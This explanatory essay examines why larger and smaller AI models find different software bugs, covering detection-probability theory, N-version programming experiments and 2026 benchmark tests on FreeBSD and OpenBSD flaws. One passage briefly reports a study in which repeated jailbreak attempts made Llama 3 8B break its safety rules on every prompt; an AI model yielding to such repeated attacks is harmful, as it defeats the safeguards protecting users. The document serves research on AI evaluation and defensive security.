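# Why smaller and larger AI models find different software bugs, and what this means for combining and scoring them

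## Uneven abilities, and how AI models look for bugs

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, have become good at reading a program's source code and reporting security flaws in it. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed the published evidence for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two universities. They found that by November 2026, LLM-based systems had discovered, confirmed and repaired flaws in real software without human intervention.

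A bug is anything that makes a program behave wrongly, and a vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can reach and that has a security consequence. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) illustrates the difference with a service that crashes. The crash is a vulnerability if a stranger's input can cause it, because the stranger can then take the service down at will, but it is an ordinary bug if it happens only when the company's own settings file is malformed. Galea Curmi and Wilde, who work at the investment firm Georgian, scanned one production codebase with 24 models and counted 265 vulnerabilities and 511 ordinary bugs.

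With so many models on offer, at very different sizes and prices, it is natural to assume that a larger one finds whatever a smaller one finds, and then some more. That may or may not be true. Suppose a program has five bugs, of which a larger model finds three and a smaller model two. There are two quite different ways for this to happen:

| | Nested: larger model | Nested: smaller model | Uneven: larger model | Uneven: smaller model |
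|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug 1 | found | found | found | found |
| Bug 2 | found | found | found | missed |
| Bug 3 | found | missed | found | missed |
| Bug 4 | missed | missed | missed | found |
| Bug 5 | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

In the nested version, the stronger model can do everything the weaker one can, and more. Running the smaller model as well adds cost but finds no more bugs. In the uneven (or jagged) version, the model that is better overall is still worse on some tasks. Here the two models together find four bugs, one more than the larger model alone. Each model's total is the same in both versions, so a leaderboard of totals does not show the difference. Ranking models by one number works best when abilities are nested, which is an explicit assumption of item response theory, the statistics behind school tests.

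### Where the phrase comes from

Security writers borrowed the term "jagged frontier" from management research. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues first circulated in 2023, reports an experiment that gave realistic tasks to 758 consultants, some of whom used the AI model GPT-4. The model improved their work on 18 tasks. On another task, chosen to lie beyond the model's abilities, 84% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60 to 71% of those with it.

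Jaggedness in this sense compares a model with people. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), a model whose strengths and weaknesses followed the human pattern would count as smooth. The paper's worked example shows that comparing two models is a different matter. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about two standard deviations above the human experts on a mathematics contest and one below the human average on a set of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was still much stronger at the mathematics than at the puzzles, but it beat the older model on both. So models can be jagged compared with people and still be nested relative to each other, provided their gaps fall in the same places.

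The phrase reached security work in April 2026. On 7 April, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it restricted to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. By 9 April, Fort had replied in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models recovered much of the same analysis when given the relevant code, and that the ranking of models changed from task to task. Fort changed the meaning of the phrase by using it to describe differences between models. Fort also founded AISLE, which operates its own AI bug-finding system, and the essay's main thesis, that the system around the model matters more than the model, suits that business.

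### The stages of a bug hunt

Finding vulnerabilities in code involves a series of different tasks. One flaw that Galea Curmi and Wilde found is a useful example. It was in a gateway, which they call Conduit to protect its users, that takes requests from callers and passes them on to AI providers. A caller could influence where the gateway sent a request and the credentials attached to it.

Searching for bugs begins with choosing which files to read. Large projects can have hundreds of thousands of files, and reading each one carefully costs money. For Conduit, a simple scanner made this choice instead of a language model, picking out about 150 files by searching for suspicious patterns. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) argues for testing this step separately, because understanding a file that is known to be faulty is a different ability from deciding where to spend effort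 across a whole project and when to stop.

The next step is spotting the defect, in which a model reads the chosen files and proposes what might be wrong. In the gateway, the checks on the address sat in several places, and one old route skipped them all.

Someone or something then has to check the proposal, because another part of the program may already block the bad input, in which case there is no vulnerability. Galea Curmi and Wilde rank the evidence in levels. The lowest is the model's report alone. Next is a report that survives a second reading by the same model, followed by one that a different model cannot refute. Above these are a test program that triggers the flaw on a local copy, and then one that triggers it on the faulty version but not on the repaired one. The highest level is confirmation by the software's maintainers or an entry in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities.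 The gateway flaw had a working test program.

The next step is to rate the bug's severity, usually on a scale from 0 to 10 called CVSS, to decide what gets fixed first. The last step is to fix it. The gateway needs one check on the final address immediately before the request goes out. Lbath and colleagues count a fix as correct only if it removes the underlying cause without breaking the software, and treat passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient. Fort adds another stage, building a working attack, which defenders need much less often.

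A model can be good at one of these jobs and poor at another partly because the jobs call for opposite tendencies. A model that flags anything odd will do well at spotting defects and badly at dismissing false alarms. In AISLE's tests, for instance, most of the models that found a famous flaw also reported it in the corrected code.

The checking stage can also discard real defects, which the false-report rate doesn't measure. In the Conduit study, each model reviewed its own findings before anyone else did. For both GPT-5.6 Sol and the later of two DeepSeek V4 Pro versions, about 6% of the vulnerability reports that survived this review were false or unresolved. But GPT-5.6 Sol had kept 98% of the real defects it had found, while the DeepSeek model had discarded nearly a quarter of its own.

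Even models that are strong elsewhere seem to be weak at judging severity. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, gave eight models 240 vulnerability reports whose severity the software's vendor and the reporter had already agreed on. With prompting alone, the best result was the correct severity level for just under 50% of the reports, compared with 39% for always answering "medium". Most errors overstated the severity, and when the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. Feng and colleagues sensibly suggest that models can justify a high score with one plausible route to serious harm, whereas a low score requires ruling out every such route, and reports rarely contain enough information to do that.

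Those models were mostly old ones, such as GPT-4o, but the problem apparently persists in newer ones. Anthropic arranged for reviews of 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and outside security firms did nearly all of the reviews. About nine in ten of the findings (1,587) were real flaws, but the model had overrated about three in ten of those, leaving 1,094 that deserved the rating.

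The evidence on fixing is more mixed. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), on flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), cites a test in which GPT-5.2 scored 90.2% on repairs once it knew which mechanism was broken, which suggests that finding the flaw is the hard part. But *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet), a study by the password-manager company 1Password, found that two newer models rarely produced a complete fix for six complex vulnerabilities. The models often closed only some of the faulty paths, or passed the tests without fixing the cause. The studies used different kinds of software, and 1Password picked hard cases and required a fix to close every known path without wrongly changing the program's behaviour. I wouldn't use these studies to rank finding and fixing by difficulty in general, because how hard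 a repair is depends on the bug and on what counts as repaired.

### Terms for counting bugs

Studies of bug finding use a few terms, and the small differences between them matter a lot. The examples below come from Galea Curmi and Wilde, except the one for precision, which uses Anthropic's figures.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The software around a model that gives it prompts, tools, files and checks | One scanner, with five different agent programs inside it, drove 24 models |
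| Run | One complete pass of one model and harness over the same code | 24 models, two passes each: 48 runs |
| Root cause | The single underlying defect to which several differently worded reports may refer | Three reports about the gateway's missing address check would count as 1 |
| Validation | Checking whether a reported bug is real | Of 1,091 distinct claims, 841 proved real, 243 false, and 7 stayed uncertain |
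| Precision | The share of reports that are real bugs | 1,587 of 1,752 = 91% |
| Recall | The share of real bugs that a model reports | Composer-2.5 found 17 of 21 known vulnerabilities = 81% |
| Coverage | The share of a stated set of bugs that at least one run in a group finds | Two runs of GLM-5.3 found 160 of 265 = 60% |
| Overlap (Jaccard index) | Bugs that both of two runs or models find, divided by bugs that either finds | 127 and 115 found, 82 shared: 82 ÷ 160 = 0.51 |

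Root causes are hard to count because models can describe the same one in different ways. One model may report the gateway's old route, another an unchecked spelling of a field name, and a third a problem with redirects, when all three result from the lack of a single check on the final address. Counting these reports separately makes the models seem to have found different bugs, but merging reports too readily hides real differences. Galea Curmi and Wilde call matching reports to root causes the hardest part of scaling up their study.

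Lbath and colleagues point out that the reports a system delivers on real software can be checked, but there is no list of the vulnerabilities it missed. Recall figures therefore come from collections of known bugs, while studies of live projects report precision or coverage. Precision varies widely in practice, and the confirmed shares that Lbath and colleagues give range from about 5% of the reports that the data-transfer tool curl received in 2025 to 97% at the encryption library wolfSSL.

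Coverage can overstate recall. The 265 vulnerabilities in the example are those that at least one of the 48 runs found, so a flaw that every run missed does not lower any model's coverage. Further work on the same code found 65 confirmed defects, including ordinary bugs, that none of the 48 runs had found. GLM-5.3's true recall was therefore probably lower than 60%, by an unknown amount.

Two runs of the same model, GLM-5.3, over identical code shared only about half of their combined finds. If two different models also share half, that alone doesn't show uneven ability, because the difference may come from chance variation between runs.

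### What "smaller" means

People usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the values set during training. Many models now use a design called mixture of experts, which uses only some of the parameters to process each token (a word or piece of a word). These active parameters largely determine what the model costs to run. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. GPT-OSS-120b has about 120 billion and activates 5.1 billion, whereas Qwen3 32B uses all of its 32 billion for every token. GPT-OSS-120b is therefore nearly four times the size of Qwen3 32B by total parameters, but less than a sixth of its size by active parameters. Both measures are valid, so "the smaller model" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which one they mean.

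Many commercial models have no published size. Fort's comparison lists the size of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite only as "Google lightweight". That leaves the makers' own tiers, such as Google's Flash and Pro. Tiers are a fair guide within one maker's range at one time, but they are much less useful for comparing models from different makers, or a new cheap model with an old expensive one.

Price is a poor indicator of a model's size and should be a last resort. The cost of a run depends on the price per token and the number of tokens used, and the same model can use many more tokens in one run than in another. In the Conduit study, a run of GLM-5.1 cost about $13 with a bare prompt and $71 with a long, carefully engineered one. Cost per confirmed vulnerability is an even worse indicator of size, because it also depends on how much the model finds. Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, cost $0.37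 per vulnerability, while Gemma 4, with 31 billion, cost $0.01. Gemini 3.5 Flash, from a lower tier, was the most expensive of the 24 models at $2.90, more than twice the figure for Anthropic's Opus 5. GLM-5.3-Flash was free because its maker was previewing it under another name.

A model's size is not a reliable measure of its strength either. Qwen 3.8 found 96 vulnerabilities per run on average, while the slightly larger Gemma 4 found 21 and Opus 5 found 76.5. A small model that beats a bigger one may just be the stronger model, and the two could still be nested, with the smaller model able to find every bug the bigger one can. Their abilities are uneven only if each model is better than the other at finding some of the bugs.

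## Theory: when a second, weaker bug finder adds something

A model can find a bug in one run and miss it in another. Two runs of GLM-5.3 over the same code shared only about half of their finds. It is therefore more realistic to give each bug a detection probability for each model than to treat it as either within the model's reach or out of it, as the earlier table of five bugs does. This probability is the chance that one run of the model, in a given harness, reports the bug.

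Suppose a model has a 50% chance of finding some bug. Two runs both miss it with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so at least one of them finds it 75% of the time. The same reasoning works for any number of runs, whether they come from one model or several. Multiply together the chances that each run misses the bug, and subtract the result from one:

chance of finding the bug = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

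Here p₁ is the detection probability for the first run, p₂ for the second, and so on up to run k. Adding up the results for all the bugs gives the number of bugs the runs should find on average, and dividing that by the total number of bugs gives the expected coverage.

When a model's findings vary from run to run, "nested" has to mean that, for each bug, the larger model is at least as likely as the smaller one to find it. The smaller model can still find something new, because the larger model sometimes misses a bug that it usually finds. So the fair comparison is between running the smaller model and running the larger one again.

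### What an average leaves out

Imagine three sets of bugs, and a model that finds half of each set in a typical run. In the first set, every bug has a 50% chance. In the second, the chances spread evenly from 0 to 100%. In the third, most bugs are either very easy or very hard for the model (a beta distribution with both parameters at ½). A single run can't tell these sets apart, but further runs can:

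| Runs | Still unfound: every bug at 50% | Still unfound: chances spread evenly | Still unfound: mostly very easy or very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 18% |
| 100 | about 0% | 1% | 6% |

Running a model repeatedly finds the easy bugs quickly and the rest slowly. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured this slowing progress by letting models of the time attempt programming and mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of a set of contest programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On a set of real software issues, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. For several models, the share of problems solved at least once rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of attempts grew tenfold.

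For any single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k, but the unsolved share of a whole set can fall more slowly, following a power law. This means that the share eventually falls in proportion to k⁻ᵇ for some constant b. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the exponential curve for individual problems and proved that the two patterns are compatible. Under mild technical conditions, the power law appears if and only if the number of problems with success probability p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ as p approaches zero. The smaller b is, the more near-impossible problems there are.

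In the table above, the evenly spread set has b = 1, so doubling the runs roughly halves what is left. The last set has b = ½, so halving what is left takes four times as many runs.

Not every set of problems has a tail of very hard ones. Schaeffer and colleagues also studied attempts to make models break their safety rules, and Llama 3 8B broke them on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts. With no near-impossible prompts, the attacks' success rate climbed faster than any power law. Repeated attempts are useless when the chance of success on each one is zero or close to it. In Brown and colleagues' tests, an older family of models called Pythia solved none of the contest programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

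### A worked example

This example has four bugs and two models. The first two columns of numbers are the detection probabilities for a single run, and the other two are calculated from the formula.

| | One larger run | One smaller run | Two larger runs | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Bug 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Bug 3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
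| Bug 4 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Expected finds | 2.25 | 1.50 | 2.80 | 2.90 |

The smaller model is worse on three of the four bugs and finds a third fewer bugs per run. Yet after one run of the larger model, running the smaller model adds slightly more than running the larger one again. Replacing the larger model's second run with a run of the smaller model loses 0.33 expected finds on the first three bugs and gains 0.43 on bug 4.

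If the smaller model's chance of finding bug 4 falls from 0.5 to 0.2, it is still four times as likely as the larger model to find that bug. But one run of each model now finds only 2.61 bugs on average, compared with 2.80 for two runs of the larger model. The two options find the same number on average when the smaller model's chance on bug 4 is about 0.4. So a weaker model can be better at finding a particular bug and still add less than a second run of the larger model.

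### The general condition

If the larger model's miss rate on a bug is *a* and the smaller model's is *b*, two runs of the larger model both miss the bug with probability a², and one run of each model leaves it unfound with probability a × b. Using one run of each therefore finds more bugs on average than running the larger model twice when the average of a × b over all the bugs is less than the average of a².

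Both averages split into two parts. The average of a² equals the square of the average miss rate plus the variance, which measures how much the miss rate differs from bug to bug. The average of a × b equals the product of the two average miss rates plus the covariance, which is positive if the two models tend to struggle with the same bugs and negative if each tends to struggle where the other does well. So mixing beats repetition when:

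mean(a) × mean(b) + Cov(a, b) < mean(a)² + Var(a)

In the worked example, the average miss rate is 0.4375 for the larger model and 0.625 for the smaller one, the covariance is 0.003 and the variance of *a* is 0.109. The left side is 0.276 and the right side is 0.301, so mixing is better. With the lower figure for bug 4, the smaller model's average miss rate rises to 0.7 and the covariance to 0.041. The left side is then 0.348 while the right side stays at 0.301, so repetition is better.

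Rearranging the terms shows the trade more clearly:

mean(a) × (mean(b) − mean(a)) < Var(a) − Cov(a, b)

The left side is the loss from using a weaker finder, and the right side is the gain from its different blind spots. If the larger model is at least as good on every bug, *a* is never greater than *b*, so *a*² is never greater than *a* × *b* and mixing can't do better. One run of each model can therefore beat two runs of the larger model only if the smaller model is better at finding some bugs, and even then it may not.

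In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) worked out this theory for human inspectors and software tests. They applied it to an earlier experiment in which computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway signalling programs. After exclusions, 27 students had read the code and 36 had tested the running program. In the second program, 94% of the testers and only 15% of the readers missed one fault, while 28% of the testers and 81% of the readers missed another.

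Each student in this experiment is like one run, and the share of students who missed a fault estimates its miss rate. From these rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated what two people would leave unfound on average:

| | Two readers | Two testers | One of each | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 23.5% | 28.2% | 19.9% | +0.004 |
| Program 2 | 25.3% | 32.9% | 17.9% | −0.038 |

A mixed pair was best for both programs, even though testers were the weaker group and the covariance for the first program was slightly positive. A negative covariance is therefore not necessary for a mixed pair to be best, nor is it sufficient. The two methods differed most on faults involving the labels for train routes, which made up a quarter of all faults. When Littlewood and colleagues recalculated for a program in which half the faults were of this kind, two testers did very slightly better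 than the mixed pair (19.2% unfound against 19.4%), despite a negative covariance. So the better pairing depends on the kinds of bugs in the code as well as on the finders, and a result from one project may not hold for another.

If two methods leave the same share of bugs unfound when each is repeated, using one of each is always at least as good as repeating either, and strictly better unless their miss rates are identical on every bug. We can conclude this without knowing the covariance. A mixture is therefore the natural first choice for models of similar strength. The choice is harder when one model is clearly weaker.

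### Programs that fail together

The algebra comes from earlier work on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and all the versions run and vote. Engineers hoped this would make critical software safer. If the versions failed independently, two programs that each failed once in a thousand uses would fail together once in a million.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in the NASA memorandum *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is too hopeful even when the teams never communicate. They proved that separately written programs fail independently only if the proportion of all programmers whose program would fail is the same for every input that can occur. Otherwise, the chance that two programs both fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of that proportion across inputs, just as for two runs of one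 bug finder. If the first program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the second is more likely to fail too.

The error can be large. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example with five inputs and four possible programs. A program picked at random fails 0.58% of the time. Squaring that gives a 0.003% chance that two programs fail together, but the true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times higher.

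Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages. An input that is hard for one team may then be easy for the other. A covariance replaces the variance, and because it can be negative, two programs could in principle fail together even less often than if their failures were independent. In bug finding, bugs take the place of inputs and misses take the place of failures. Two runs of one model are like two teams using the same method, and runs of two different models are like teams using different methods.

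#### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of independence in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities write the same program from one specification, without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the screening would not filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

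Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if the programs failed independently, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The gap was about 100 standard deviations, far more than chance could explain. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, several students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision.

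In the bitter dispute that followed, Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at UCLA, and former students argued that the programs came from a casual classroom process with too little testing, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own experiment with six programs, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

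In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had never reported a statistical test of independence. Counting identical faults does not test independence, because different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. Its analysis, in which one of the critics, John Kelly, took part, also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson seem to have been right on the substance, although their result came from one small program and they said it might not extend to others.

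Voting among three programs still cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004. This is a large benefit, although correlated mistakes made it much smaller than it would have been if the programs had failed independently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the original specification with five agent systems and 23 models. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same geometric mistake, calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. The mistake appeared in programs from several agent systems and in all three programming languages, so using a different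 tool or language often made little difference.

Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Some of that improvement came from outvoting a single bad program, which caused more than half of all the failures and which almost any two partners would outvote. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) also found that programs from different models fail together less often than programs from one model, but far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

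These experiments are about writing programs, so their numbers don't carry over to finding bugs. But they are a good reason not to assume that two models from different companies miss bugs independently of each other.

### Cheap runs and shrinking gains

So far each run has counted the same, whatever it costs. Suppose instead that five runs of the smaller model cost as much as one run of the larger. The table shows three ways of spending the price of two larger runs in the worked example, first with the original probabilities and then with a smaller model that can never find bug 3:

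| Spending | Expected finds | If the smaller model can never find bug 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two larger runs | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| One larger and five smaller runs | 3.64 | 3.44 |
| Ten smaller runs | 3.62 | 2.97 |

Running a small model repeatedly is effective as long as it has some chance of finding the bug. If seven runs of the smaller model cost as much as one run of the larger model, the smaller model would be the better buy for all four bugs, including those it seems very unlikely to find in a single run. With that price gap, even a smaller model that finds only bugs the larger one can also find may be worth running. But more runs don't help with a bug the smaller model has no chance of finding, which is the best argument for keeping the larger model in the mixture.

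Brown and colleagues give a real example of trading one attempt by a stronger model for several by a weaker one. On a set of software issues, five attempts per issue by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for a total of $10.80. A single attempt per issue solved 24% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These prices and models are long out of date, and repeated attempts by a weaker model didn't always win even then. With the same amount of computing, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved more problems than the 70-billion-parameter version on three mathematics sets, but the larger model almost always solved more on contest programming.

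The gain from each added run also shrinks, because a new run adds only the bugs that every earlier run missed. In the worked example, the larger model's first run finds 2.25 bugs on average, and the next four add 0.55, 0.21, 0.11 and 0.07. By then, bug 4 is nearly all that is left to find. The larger model would need 45 runs for a 90% chance of finding it, and the smaller model would need four.

This changes which model to run next. After two larger runs, a third adds 0.21 finds, while a smaller run adds 0.49. Even if the smaller model's chance on bug 4 is reduced to 0.2, a smaller run adds 0.22, slightly more than another larger one. So a weak model that would be the wrong choice for the second run can be the right choice for the third, because by then the larger model has found most of the bugs it is good at finding. In a related result, Littlewood and colleagues (in the 2000 paper) proved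 that when methods are equally effective, alone and in comparable combinations, it is best to use all of them and spread the runs as evenly as possible.

### Where real scans break the theory

The theory assumes that runs succeed or fail independently on any given bug. Runs that share a step break this assumption. Suppose a harness opens a certain file half of the time, and the model always spots the bug once it reads the file, so each run has a 50% chance of finding it. If each run chooses its own files, two runs find the bug 75% of the time. If all runs use the same list, the chance stays at 50% however many runs there are. In the Conduit scan, one simple scanner picked about 150 files for all 24 models, so any of them would have been unlikely to find a bug that could only be seen in other files. Dependence between runs can also help, for instance when a harness gives later runs the earlier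 findings and directs them to look at something else.

The formula also counts a bug as found whenever a run reports it, which leaves out the work of checking reports. Each extra run adds false reports as well as real ones, so ten cheap scans may not save money if an engineer must read all ten sets of reports. Brown and colleagues had trouble picking out correct answers to mathematics problems that had no automatic check. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the largest gain from the usual ways of choosing an answer was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

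The calculation also gives every bug equal weight, so a model that finds three more trivial bugs looks better than one that finds one more critical flaw. Littlewood and colleagues also had a version of their theory that weights each fault by how often it makes the program fail, and the same inequality holds for the weighted averages. For security, the weights would have to reflect severity, and Feng and colleagues found that models judge severity poorly.

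Nobody knows the detection probabilities in advance, and a few runs give only a rough estimate of them. A model with a 10% chance of finding a bug in each run has about a 35% chance of missing it in all of ten runs, so ten misses don't show that the model can't find it. When there are many runs, we can estimate the chance that a group of *k* runs finds the bug with a formula that Brown and colleagues took from a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues. If *c* out of *N* runs found the bug, the estimate is one minus the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain none of the *c* successful ones. With two successes in ten runs, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain neither success, so the estimate is 53%.

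The most serious difficulty is that the results of a live scan leave out the bugs that every run missed, which inflates coverage and also makes finders look more complementary than they are. The averages and the covariance should include these bugs. Suppose that two models each find half of 100 bugs, independently of each other. On average, both find the same 25, each finds another 25 alone, and both miss the remaining 25. Their covariance is zero. But among the 75 bugs that were found, each model found every bug the other missed, so someone who sees only those 75 may conclude that the models complement each other perfectly.

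## Tests on known bugs in isolated code and whole files

The theory doesn't settle whether smaller models are better at finding some real bugs. The most direct way to check is to give models code with a known flaw and see which ones find it. Most of the 2026 tests of this kind use flaws that Anthropic had announced were found by Claude Mythos Preview. The testers knew where each flaw was and what caused it, and their tests differ mainly in how much of this they told the models.

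### AISLE's tests on single functions

In the AISLE tests of April 2026, each model received a short piece of code in a single request, with no tools or other files.

One piece was a Java exercise from OWASP, an organisation that promotes software security. It looks like a case of SQL injection, a flaw in which a user's text becomes part of a database command. The program builds a list and puts one item from it into the command:

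| Step | List afterwards |
|---|---|
| Add "safe" | "safe" |
| Add the user's text | "safe", user's text |
| Add "moresafe" | "safe", user's text, "moresafe" |
| Remove item 0 | user's text, "moresafe" |
| Take item 1 | "moresafe" goes into the command |

Java counts list items from zero, so item 1 is the second one. The user's text never reaches the database, so the code is safe, but only by accident.

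Fort tried this on more than 25 models. GPT-OSS-20b got it right, as did DeepSeek R1 in all four attempts and OpenAI's o3 in all three. GPT-OSS-120b got it wrong, as did GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in three attempts each. Of 13 Anthropic models, eight failed, four got partial or borderline marks, and only Opus 4.6 clearly passed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 confidently answered that item 1 was the user's text.

Fort overstates the result in describing it as close to inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse. DeepSeek R1 is a large model, with 671 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was right three times out of three while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong three times. The clearest reversal is between the two GPT-OSS models, which have the same maker and published sizes, but each had only one attempt. GPT-OSS-120b also worked through the list in its reasoning but still called the code critically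 vulnerable, so its mistake was in the verdict. The exercise is public, and Fort thinks it almost certainly appears in the models' training data.

The other two pieces of code contained real flaws. One came from the part of FreeBSD, a free operating system, that checks the credentials of computers asking for files over a network. The code copies the credentials into a 128-byte space after a 32-byte header without checking that they fit in the remaining 96 bytes. Fort told the models that the data came from the network and that the sender set its length. All eight models in this test found the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token.

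The last flaw had been in OpenBSD, a related system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. It is in code that tracks which data another computer has received. The numbers that label the data restart from zero after reaching a maximum (wraparound), and the code compares two numbers incorrectly when they are about two billion apart. It also doesn't check the lower end of a range that the other computer reports. Together, these mistakes can make the system follow an invalid pointer and crash. Fort's prompt included advice to consider wraparound, but GPT-OSS-120b still stood out. It explained how the mistakes lead to the crash and proposed essentially the same fix that OpenBSD had made, and Fort graded it A+. Qwen3 32B got an F for declaring the code robust.

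### The repaired code

After the essay appeared, a reader, Chase Brower, gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran seven models on both versions, three times each in most cases. The models found the flaw in every completed run on the faulty version, but they called the repaired version safe in only 6 of 19 runs. In the other 13, they most often argued that a negative length could get past the new check, which is impossible because the program stores the length as a type of number that can't be negative.

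This weakens the claim that the models "found" the flaw. A warning is informative only if the model would have given none for sound code. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 gave the same verdict on both versions every time, so their verdicts could not be used to tell the versions apart. Their explanations were more useful. On the faulty version, the models identified the missing check and mostly got the sizes right, so a reader could have confirmed the flaw by checking the explanation. But at this rate of false alarms, scanning 1,000 functions with only one faulty would produce about 680 false reports along with the real one. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, since the repaired function still looks dangerous and the prompt asked about vulnerabilities.

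All of AISLE's results for the eight models are in this table:

| Model | Java exercise | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw | Repaired FreeBSD code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | wrong | found | A+ | 3 of 3 right |
| Kimi K2 | right | found | A− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | wrong | found | B+ | 0 of 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | right | found | B− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | wrong | found | C+ | not tested |
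| GPT-OSS-20b | right | found | C | 0 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | wrong | found | D | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | right in 3 of 4 | found | F | 2 of 3 |

The models' ranking changes a lot from column to column. GPT-OSS-120b was the best on OpenBSD and on the repaired code but failed the easy Java exercise. Qwen3 32B came last on OpenBSD but second on the repaired code.

However, the Java exercise and the repaired code test whether a model can dismiss a false alarm. Only the FreeBSD and OpenBSD tests measure whether it can find a flaw. Every model found the easy FreeBSD flaw, but Fort passed only two of them on the harder OpenBSD one. Gemma got its B+ there for tracing the crash without identifying its causes. These results fit nested ability, since they include no bug that a weaker finder caught and a stronger one missed. So AISLE's tests are evidence that a model can be good at one stage of a bug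 hunt and bad at another, but not that weaker finders catch bugs that stronger ones miss. The larger commercial models didn't take the FreeBSD and OpenBSD tests.

### Whole files instead of single functions

The main objection to these tests is that Fort had already chosen the right function for the models, and that choosing it is the hardest part of the work. The FreeBSD kernel has about 7.5 million lines of code. Fort accepted that the results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve alone, but argued that a well-designed harness would narrow the search to pieces of code about as small as those in the tests.

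Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much the narrowing helps. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the two files containing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, and then gave them only the faulty functions. Each model had eight runs per test, with a plain request to find the vulnerability. The table shows how many of the eight runs mentioned the correct function at all, even as a secondary finding:

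| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 8 | 8 | 1 | 7 |

(For DeepSeek on the FreeBSD function, Semgrep's text reports eight failures, but its run-by-run results credit the model with the right function four times.)

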